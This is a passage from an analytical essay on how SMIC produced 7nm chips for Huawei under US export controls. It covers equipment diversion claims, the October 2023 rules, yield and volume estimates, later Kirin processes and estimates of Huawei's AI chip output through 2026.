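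The sales figures Fuller cites don't fit his explanation well. Applied Materials and Lam Research sold less in China for nearly three quarters after the rules came out, and their sales recovered only in the third quarter of 2023, when the phone appeared. New American machines therefore can't have contributed much to its chip. Fuller's case is stronger for spare parts, because the Shanghai factory had to keep running through those months without American engineers, though even there his evidence comes from interviews.

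He also found a mistake in the October 2022 rules that illustrates how poorly some of them fitted their purpose. The bureau meant to control lithography machines that could print a half-pitch of 45nm or less. To calculate a machine's half-pitch, it used the standard formula, k₁ × λ / NA, but fixed k₁ at 0.35. For the best DUV machines this gives

0.35 × 193nm / 1.35 ≈ 50nm

which is above the threshold, so the rule did not catch them. In practice engineers get k₁ down to about 0.27, and the same machines print 38nm.

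Patel, Afzal Ahmad and Myron Xie made a more serious accusation in SemiAnalysis's article on the Kirin 9000S. They argued that SMIC was buying tools for "28nm" production, which the rules allowed, and moving them to its 7nm lines. Most tools for deposition, etching, cleaning and measuring work at both nodes, so a supplier can't tell from the order where a machine will end up. The article suggested that some people at the equipment companies knew and were "turning a blind eye". Patel explained on ChinaTalk that they might know because engineers who help a customer deposit very narrow copper lines can see that the lines are closer together than in any 14nm process.

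SMIC could easily have done this, but it is hard to prove that it did. The article gives no source for the diversion, and elsewhere the authors cited "rumors from China". Allen put the claim to people in the industry, who disagreed with each other. One called the illegal diversion of materials and spare parts "rampant", even after October 2022. Others said the rumours about complete machines were entirely false, and that third parties, not American companies, were diverting the parts. Several said SMIC was using shell companies. Allen concluded that nobody had proved or disproved any of it.

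One case of unlicensed shipments has since become public. In February 2026 Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million, twice the value of the goods and the legal maximum, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026). In 2021 and 2022 the company had sent ion implanters, which shoot charged atoms into silicon to change its electrical properties, to its Korean subsidiary for assembly and then on to China without a licence. The bureau identified the customer only as a company added to the Entity List in 2020. It was almost certainly SMIC, since Reuters had reported in 2023 that prosecutors were investigating Applied's shipments to SMIC in those years.

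The settlement shows that SMIC did not get all its American machines legally. But it is weak support for SemiAnalysis' account, because the violation was Applied's failure to ask for a licence, which could have happened without SMIC lying about 28nm. Factories use ion implanters at every node, and the bureau did not specify which factory received these. Applied might even have got a licence for some of them under the "uniquely required" test if it had asked early enough.

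Allen's explanation fits the dates best of the three. SMIC had the machines and a working 7nm process before the October 2022 rules. Loose licensing and diversion may have helped it keep the machines running, add more and so produce more chips, but the first Kirin 9000S did not depend on either.

SMIC probably broke US law by supplying Huawei, wherever the machines came from. The 2020 licence requirement applied no matter when a foundry had bought its American equipment, and Allen thought SMIC had violated it. The rule restrained TSMC because TSMC wanted to keep doing business with American suppliers and customers, but SMIC was already on the Entity List and had much less to lose.

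### Whether SMIC did it without Western equipment

Some accounts claim that SMIC made its 7nm chips without Western equipment, and TechInsights is partly responsible. It put the claim in the headline of its 2022 comparison of SMIC's and TSMC's processes, although it wrote in the text below only that sanctions restricted SMIC's access to "the most advanced equipment technologies". TechInsights' *How SMIC joined the ranks of Intel, TSMC, and Samsung* repeats the claim in full. Both publications concern the MinerVa chip. When TechInsights announced its findings on the Kirin 9000S, Dan Hutcheson said only that China had managed without EUV tools, which is correct.

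The broader claim is wrong. Allen wrote that no 7nm factory in the world operates without American technology that the United States controls. His industry sources consistently said that China's equipment makers together could not supply even 10 percent of the types of advanced machine such a factory needs. Fuller found that Chinese companies had no commercial presence in lithography and had made very little progress in the inspection and measuring machines that yield depends on. Koc and Hawkins' report then named the foreign suppliers.

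Huawei probably relied on American technology to design the chip as well. The only mature software for designing 7nm chips came from American companies, which had not been allowed to renew Huawei's licences since 2020. Huawei had announced its own tools for 14nm design only in March 2023, too late to design a chip that went on sale that August. Industry officials told Allen that Huawei had most likely used pirated copies of the American software.

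### Reactions, and the rules of October 2023

Chinese state media presented the phone as proof that the controls had failed. One editorial quoted by CSIS said it "shows how ineffective Washington's tech sanctions have been", and state outlets shared joke pictures of Raimondo as a saleswoman for the phone. Hutcheson called the chip a "slap in the face" to the United States. Allen objected that a policy can fall short of its aims without being useless. Huawei had lost most of its phone business because of the controls, and even the 60 million phones it reportedly hoped to sell in 2024 would be a quarter of its 2019 total.

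In early September, National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan declined to comment until officials knew more about the chip's "character and composition". Allen found the surprise in Washington more remarkable than the chip, because Chinese executives had discussed such a phone publicly in July.

On 14 September ten Republican members of the House, led by Michael McCaul of the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2023), wrote to Alan Estevez at the Commerce Department. They were "extremely troubled and perplexed" by his bureau's inability to write and enforce effective rules. They wanted the bureau to revoke every existing licence for SMIC and Huawei and to deny SMIC all items under US export law, "not just those below 14nm". They also called for full financial sanctions on both companies, a ban on imports of SMIC's chips and criminal charges against executives. Denying SMIC all items would have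 closed the "uniquely required" gap, but SMIC would still have had the machines it already owned.

Senator Marco Rubio (2023) wrote to Raimondo the same day. He called the launch "conspicuously timed" with her trip and demanded similar measures, including penalties for foreign chipmakers that knowingly evaded the sanctions. He was more careful than the House members about the chip, writing that Huawei and SMIC might have relied on uneconomical processes or on stockpiled or smuggled foreign chips. TechInsights had already ruled out a stockpiled processor, though the phone's memory chips came from the South Korean company SK Hynix, which said it had stopped dealing with Huawei. Rubio also blamed the licences that let Qualcomm and Intel sell Huawei less advanced chips. Those sales may have helped Huawei survive, but they did not give SMIC chipmaking equipment.

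Raimondo told Congress on 19 September that the government had no evidence of 7nm production at scale, and promised that revised rules would address members' concerns. The Bureau of Industry and Security published them on 17 October. *All In* (Goujon and Kleinhans, 2023) explained that the part most directly relevant to SMIC concerned older DUV machines. The rule classed these by overlay, the error left when a machine lines up one multi-patterning exposure with the last. The Dutch government had required licences for machines with an overlay of 1.5nm or less. The new American rule raised the limit to 2.4nm, so it also covered two older models.

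| ASML machine | Released | Overlay (nm, at most) | Dutch rule, June 2023 | US rule, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NXT:1965Ci | 2013 | 2.5 | Not controlled | Not controlled |
| NXT:1970Ci | 2013 | 2.0 | Not controlled | Controlled |
| NXT:1980Di | 2015 | 1.6 | Not controlled | Controlled |
| NXT:2000i | 2018 | 1.4 | Controlled | Controlled |
| NXT:2050i | 2020 | 1.0 | Controlled | Controlled |
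| NXT:2100i | 2022 | 0.9 | Controlled | Controlled |

The 1980 series was the important addition because TSMC had used it to expand 7nm production to more than 100,000 wafers a month, according to Patel and colleagues. The Dutch rule had therefore left China able to buy a machine already proven at 7nm.

ASML is Dutch, so the bureau also had to extend its authority over foreign machines. Until then, US law covered a foreign lithography machine only if more than 25 percent of its content was American. The bureau lowered that threshold to zero for certain machines, unless the exporting country had equivalent controls. The restriction applied to factories making advanced chips, and suppliers still had to find out which factories those were.

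Fuller thought the lithography rules were an improvement but the rest was largely a step back. The bureau had narrowed many of its technical standards, even though it had been licensing freely under the broader ones. In places it now controlled equipment "designed for" advanced nodes instead of equipment "capable of" making them, which reopened the gap that had weakened the 2020 listing. Research factories could still buy equipment, and most parts stayed outside the rules. Fuller expected the machines China had bought during 2023 to help it for about another year. But he thought SMIC would eventually fall back from 7nm to 14nm if Washington enforced the lithography rules strictly and SMIC's existing machines wore out for lack of servicing.

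## The dispute over yield and volume, 2023 to 2026

At a hearing on 19 September 2023, three weeks after the launch, Representative Darrell Issa told Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo that China had "bushwhacked" her by releasing the phone during her visit. She replied that the only good news, if there was any, was that "we don't have any evidence that they can manufacture seven nanometer at scale" (House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, *Chips on the Table*, 2024).

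Raimondo did not say how many chips would count as "scale", and Issa did not ask her to define it. Her statement was also about the evidence the government had, so it could have been true even if SMIC was making far more chips than US officials knew about.

### The first estimates

CSIS soon put numbers on SMIC's production. Industry sources told the think tank that SMIC's yield was roughly 50 percent, against the 76 percent TSMC reached in 2017. One source said SMIC could process 35,000 FinFET wafers a month and was using about a third of that capacity for 7nm chips. In a separate calculation, CSIS assumed that a wafer held 550 Huawei chips. Combining these numbers gives

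35,000 ÷ 3 × 12 × 550 × 0.5 ≈ 38.5 million working chips a year

The inputs were anonymous estimates and an assumption, and an error in any of them changes the result proportionally. But even a 30 percent yield would give about 23 million chips a year. Before the launch, Counterpoint had forecast two to four million chips for 2023, and the highest estimate Reuters reported was ten million. Those forecasts covered only the rest of 2023, so they should be compared with a few months of production. Four months at the original calculated rate would be about 13 million chips.

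Huawei's plans were larger still. According to CSIS, it expected to sell about 40 million phones in 2023, roughly half of them with the new chip. Making 20 million chips would take about six months at the calculated rate, so SMIC would have had to start well before the launch. Analysts with ties to Huawei's suppliers reported that it planned for 60 million phones in 2024, most or all with SMIC's chips. At a 50 percent yield, those chips would require about 18,000 wafers a month, more than half of SMIC's 2023 FinFET capacity, which also had to supply 14nm customers. The plan was feasible only if SMIC expanded, and industry sources expected its FinFET capacity to reach 50,000 wafers a month by the end of 2024.

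A 50 percent yield was also less costly than it sounds. If Huawei paid $10,000 a wafer, the price CSIS gives for Apple's 7nm wafers from TSMC, each working chip would cost about $36, compared with $24 at a 76 percent yield. Apple was paying TSMC an estimated $46 for each 5nm chip. SMIC probably charged more than TSMC, but a company selling expensive phones could pay well over $36 a chip. CSIS calculated that 35,000 7nm wafers a month would cost $4.2 billion a year, and the Chinese government had already put more than $100 billion into making the country self-sufficient in chips.

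### Why the size of the chip matters

By the simple yield formula, a 50 percent yield on the Kirin 9000S implies about 0.65 fatal defects per square centimetre. The same defect density gives very different yields on chips of other sizes:

| Chip | Area (mm²) | Yield at 0.65 defects per cm² |
|---|---|---|
| MinerVa mining chip | 19 | 88% |
| Kirin 9000S | 107 | 50% |
| Large AI chip with no spare circuits | 600 | 2% |

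These numbers are illustrative, because the 50 percent is an estimate, the formula is approximate, and SMIC made the mining chip with an earlier process. Still, they show how a process could be good enough for phones but close to useless for large AI chips.

A large AI chip can still be sold if it has some defects. It consists mostly of identical cores, so the factory can switch off the faulty ones and sell a slightly slower chip. Suppose a 600 mm² chip has 32 cores that together take up 80 percent of its area, and the designer accepts up to four bad ones. The remaining 20 percent must be free of defects, which happens 46 percent of the time at the same defect density. The chance that no more than four cores are bad is about 83 percent. The usable yield is therefore 0.46 × 0.83, or about 38 percent, compared with 2 percent if the whole chip had to be free of defects.

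This makes published yields for AI chips hard to interpret. Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%* relayed a forecast that SMIC's yield on such chips would be 30 percent at the end of 2025, which the article called "abysmal". Its source was a snippet of a Morgan Stanley report posted on social media. The chips were mainly Huawei's Ascend 910B, whose die measures about 665 mm².

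If every circuit on a die that size has to work, a 30 percent yield implies only 0.18 defects per square centimetre. At that defect density, the Kirin 9000S would have a yield of about 82 percent, far above the 2023 estimate. But if Huawei tolerates four bad cores out of 32, as in the example, the 2023 defect density would already give a yield of about 33 percent. A 30 percent yield is therefore consistent with either a large improvement at SMIC since 2023 or almost none.

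Huawei's Ascend 910C, its top model of 2025, joins two 665 mm² dies in one package, while the Ascend 950 of 2026 uses two dies of about 400 mm². Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in computing, thinks Huawei probably switched to smaller dies to improve yield, because it was becoming more dependent on SMIC.

### How many phones Huawei sold

On 13 October 2026, a Huawei manager said the company had shipped more than 100 million products with Kirin chips since 2023, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Announces 100 Million Shipments for Products With its Kirin Chips*. This is Huawei's own count, which may include tablets as well as phones and does not separate 7nm chips from simpler ones.

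One hundred million products over the 37 months since the Mate 60 Pro went on sale is about 32 million a year, close to the 38.5 million chips a year derived from the 2023 estimates. At 550 chips per wafer and a 50 percent yield, Huawei would have needed a little under 10,000 wafers a month. Later Kirin chips are larger, so it probably needed more, perhaps up to 15,000 if the defect density never improved.

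Independent counts of Huawei's phone sales are consistent with production on this scale, though they include every Huawei phone, whatever chip it uses. The market research firm IDC counted 46.7 million Huawei phones shipped in mainland China in 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Despite U.S. Sanctions... China’s Huawei Posts 185 Trillion Won in Sales*. Another firm, Omdia, counted 46.8 million, according to KrASIA's *Huawei nears record revenue amid ongoing US export controls*. By either count, Huawei was the country's largest phone seller for the first time since 2020. In 2024 it had 16.6 percent of a market of nearly the same size, so it sold about 47 million phones there that year too. Unless it sold far more abroad than is likely, it missed the reported target of 60 million.

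The figure of "a few million chips a year" was therefore wrong about SMIC's limits, and so was the expectation that the chips would go only into mid-range phones. Counterpoint's number for 2023 is harder to judge, because Huawei's total does not show how much of it came in the first four months. The shipments also do not show that the doubts about yield were mistaken, because Huawei could have sold 100 million products with a yield of 30 percent if SMIC gave it enough wafers and someone paid for the defective chips.

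SMIC's accounts don't show who paid for any losses on 7nm production. Its revenue reached a record $3.0 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and its net profit rose 262 percent from a year earlier to $479 million, according to Global Times' *Chinese chip giant SMIC's Q2 net profit jumps nearly 262%* (2026). These figures are for the whole company, which sells large numbers of older chips. SMIC is profitable despite any losses on 7nm production, but its 7nm lines may still depend on its other business or on subsidies.

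### The later Kirin chips

SMIC made Huawei's next two flagship phone processors, the Kirin 9010 and 9020, with N+2, the process it had used for the 9000S. In December 2025, TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* reported that the Kirin 9030, in the Mate 80 Pro Max, was made with a new process, N+3. TechInsights described N+3 as a scaled-down development of SMIC's 7nm process, still well short of TSMC's and Samsung's 5nm processes.

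SemiAnalysis, which by then ran its own teardown laboratory, published much more detail in June 2026. In *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) calculated that N+3 has a density of 113 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with 108 million for TSMC's N6, an improved 7nm process that uses some EUV. SMIC reached this density without EUV, but needed more patterning. The lowest wires in N+3 repeat every 32.5nm, so the factory has to double the lines twice with the ridge-and-wall method described earlier. The same wires in N6 repeat about every 40nm and need only one doubling. Ahmad and Wagner concluded that N+3 does not match N6 on cost or maturity, although they published no price per wafer.

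3DTested's *Huawei's latest mobile is China's most advanced process node to date* quotes Rajesh Krishnamurthy of TechInsights, who expected N+3 to face "significant yield challenges" because its wires are tightly spaced. This is a reasonable inference from the structure, but it is not based on measured yields. The Kirin 9030, at about 140 mm², is also larger than the 9000S. At the defect density assumed for 2023, its yield would be about 40 percent, compared with 50 percent for the 9000S.

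The gap in efficiency is easier to measure. The Kirin 9030 Pro performs about as well as the best Android phone chips of three years earlier. Its fastest core draws 4.5 watts, while one of Apple's low-power cores does 20 percent more integer work on 1 watt, or more than five times as much work for the same energy. SMIC is responsible for only part of the difference, because although Apple's chips are made on newer TSMC processes, Ahmad and Wagner judged Huawei's core designs to be a few generations behind as well.

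How impressive N+3 is depends on the comparison. The June article opened by saying that SMIC's tightest wires are closer together than those in Intel's newest processors, but immediately conceded that this measurement was cherry-picked. A scornful reply in TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* argued that SMIC had been four years behind in 2023 and was now six years behind. TechInsights and the article's publisher compete for the same customers, which may explain some of the tone. Their findings are compatible because SMIC has advanced since the Kirin 9000S, but TSMC has advanced faster.

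Huawei has since turned to stacking dies. Its Kirin 9050 Pro, unveiled on 7 September 2026 in a tri-fold phone, is its first mass-produced chip with a design it calls LogicFolding, according to Caixin's *Huawei Unveils First Mass-Produced Logic-Folding Chip in New Tri-Fold Phone* (2026). The design splits a circuit between dies and bonds them face to face, which shortens the wires. Huawei says transistor density rose by 53.5 percent over the previous Kirin. That figure divides the transistors in all the layers by the area of one layer, so it does not mean SMIC can print finer lines. Stacking also uses more silicon for each chip and adds a bonding step that can fail. The Huawei manager who announced the 100 million shipments said the company had been unsure at first whether "high-yield mass production" was possible, and that the results had met or exceeded expectations, but Yicai Global reports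 no yield figure from him.

### AI chips and the competition for wafers

The argument that SMIC still can't produce enough advanced chips now rests mostly on AI processors. In 2023, CSIS worried that SMIC could make perhaps ten million AI chips a year "even at low yields" if it devoted 35,000 wafers a month at 7nm to them. Actual output has been far lower, though analysts outside China disagree on the figure.

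*Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce in charge of export controls, gave Congress the lowest estimate. He warned against "a false sense of security", because China was catching up quickly. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips, gave the government a much higher estimate, according to The Wire China. Nvidia wanted to sell more of its own chips in China, and its case was stronger if Huawei was a formidable competitor.

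White House officials then produced an even higher estimate while deciding whether to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip in China. Tom's Hardware's *White House U-turn on Nvidia H200 AI accelerator exports* took the estimate from Bloomberg and presented it alongside reports of Huawei's own plans. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) cited the estimate in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Epoch AI made its own estimates for both years, basing those for 2026 on memory supply.

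| Estimate by | What it covers | Huawei AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Kessler | Production capacity, 2025 | 200,000 or fewer |
| Nvidia | Sales, 2025 | 1 million |
| Epoch AI | Production, 2025 | 800,000 |
| White House officials | Possible production of the 910C, 2026 | "a few million" |
| Reports of Huawei's plans | Production of the 910C, 2026 | 600,000 |
| Epoch AI | Production, 2026 | 1.5 million |

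The disagreement about 2025 may be partly due to people counting different things. A teardown found TSMC dies inside the Ascend 910C, and Epoch AI says Huawei had stockpiled and smuggled large numbers of foreign wafers and memory chips. A count of finished Ascends therefore overstates what SMIC made. Kessler may have meant only what China could manufacture itself, but that is not clear from his testimony as quoted.

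The Morgan Stanley snippet does not fit his estimate well either. It forecast 7,000 wafers a month in 2025, mostly for Ascend chips. About 80 dies of 665 mm² fit on a wafer, so a full year at a 30 percent yield would give two million good dies, enough for a million 910Cs. The 30 percent was a forecast for the end of the year, so the total would have been lower, but an output of only 200,000 910Cs would require an average yield of about 6 percent.

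By any of these estimates, Huawei supplies only a small part of the world's AI computing power. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* generously assumed that Huawei would make two million AI chips in 2026, and found that they would provide about 4 percent of the computing power of Nvidia's chips. Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the council, said of Huawei's chips that the company "can't make nearly enough of them".

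The scarcity of AI chips is no longer good evidence about SMIC's yield. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's main constraint by 2026 was the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that leading AI chips need, which SMIC does not make. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 includes about 1.07 million Ascend 950s, each with two 400 mm² dies. Making those dies would take about 2,500 wafers a month at a 50 percent yield and about 12,500 at 10 percent. 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* gives a projection of 60,000 wafers a month for SMIC's total advanced capacity in 2026. If that projection is even roughly right, SMIC could supply both these dies and Huawei's phone chips even with a poor yield.

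SMIC has customers besides Huawei. Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba are all increasing production of their own AI chips, and they have few places to get advanced wafers. Ahmad and Wagner report that the government has told SMIC to license its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry. According to a Reuters report cited in heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*, Hua Hong has begun making 7nm chips and should reach several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. The government may want a second source in case of further sanctions, but the order also suggests that it does not expect SMIC to meet demand alone.

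### Forecasts after the launch

Forecasters moved from whether SMIC could make 7nm chips to how many it could make, at what cost, and what would come next. The Metaculus question of December 2023 was already about 5nm. Doug Fuller had thought strict enforcement would eventually push SMIC back to 14nm, but three years later the company had moved on to its N+3 process.

SemiAnalysis changed its view too. In 2022 Dylan Patel doubted that SMIC could get beyond 7nm without EUV. Ahmad and Wagner, writing for the same firm, estimated that a future N+4 process could reach 138 million transistors per square millimetre, about the density of TSMC's 5nm process. They thought each step towards it was plausible on its own, but that the steps together would make N+4 slower to develop and more expensive than N+3. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use N+4 in an AI chip due in late 2028.

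In 2020, Goldman Sachs forecast that SMIC would first produce 7nm chips in 2023. In August 2026, the bank put SMIC's yield at 7nm and below at 23 percent for that year and projected that it would rise to 50 percent in 2030 and 75 percent in 2035, according to UDLAP Observatorio Global's *China’s advanced chip supply to surge by 2035 despite equipment bottlenecks*. TSMC's yield can exceed 90 percent, depending on the chip.

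The 23 percent yield is less than half the figure industry sources gave CSIS in 2023. SMIC now makes more large AI chips and has added a harder process, and either change would lower its average yield even if the company had not got worse at making chips.

Goldman also expected Chinese factories to supply 410,000 advanced wafers a month by 2035, after growing 46 percent a year from 2025. That growth rate implies a supply of only about 9,000 wafers a month in 2025, whereas 3DTested reported a projection that SMIC would have capacity for 45,000 by the end of that year. The two figures would roughly agree if Goldman counts only the usable part of each wafer. On Goldman's numbers, China met 8 percent of its own demand for advanced wafers in 2025 and would still fall about a third short in 2035.
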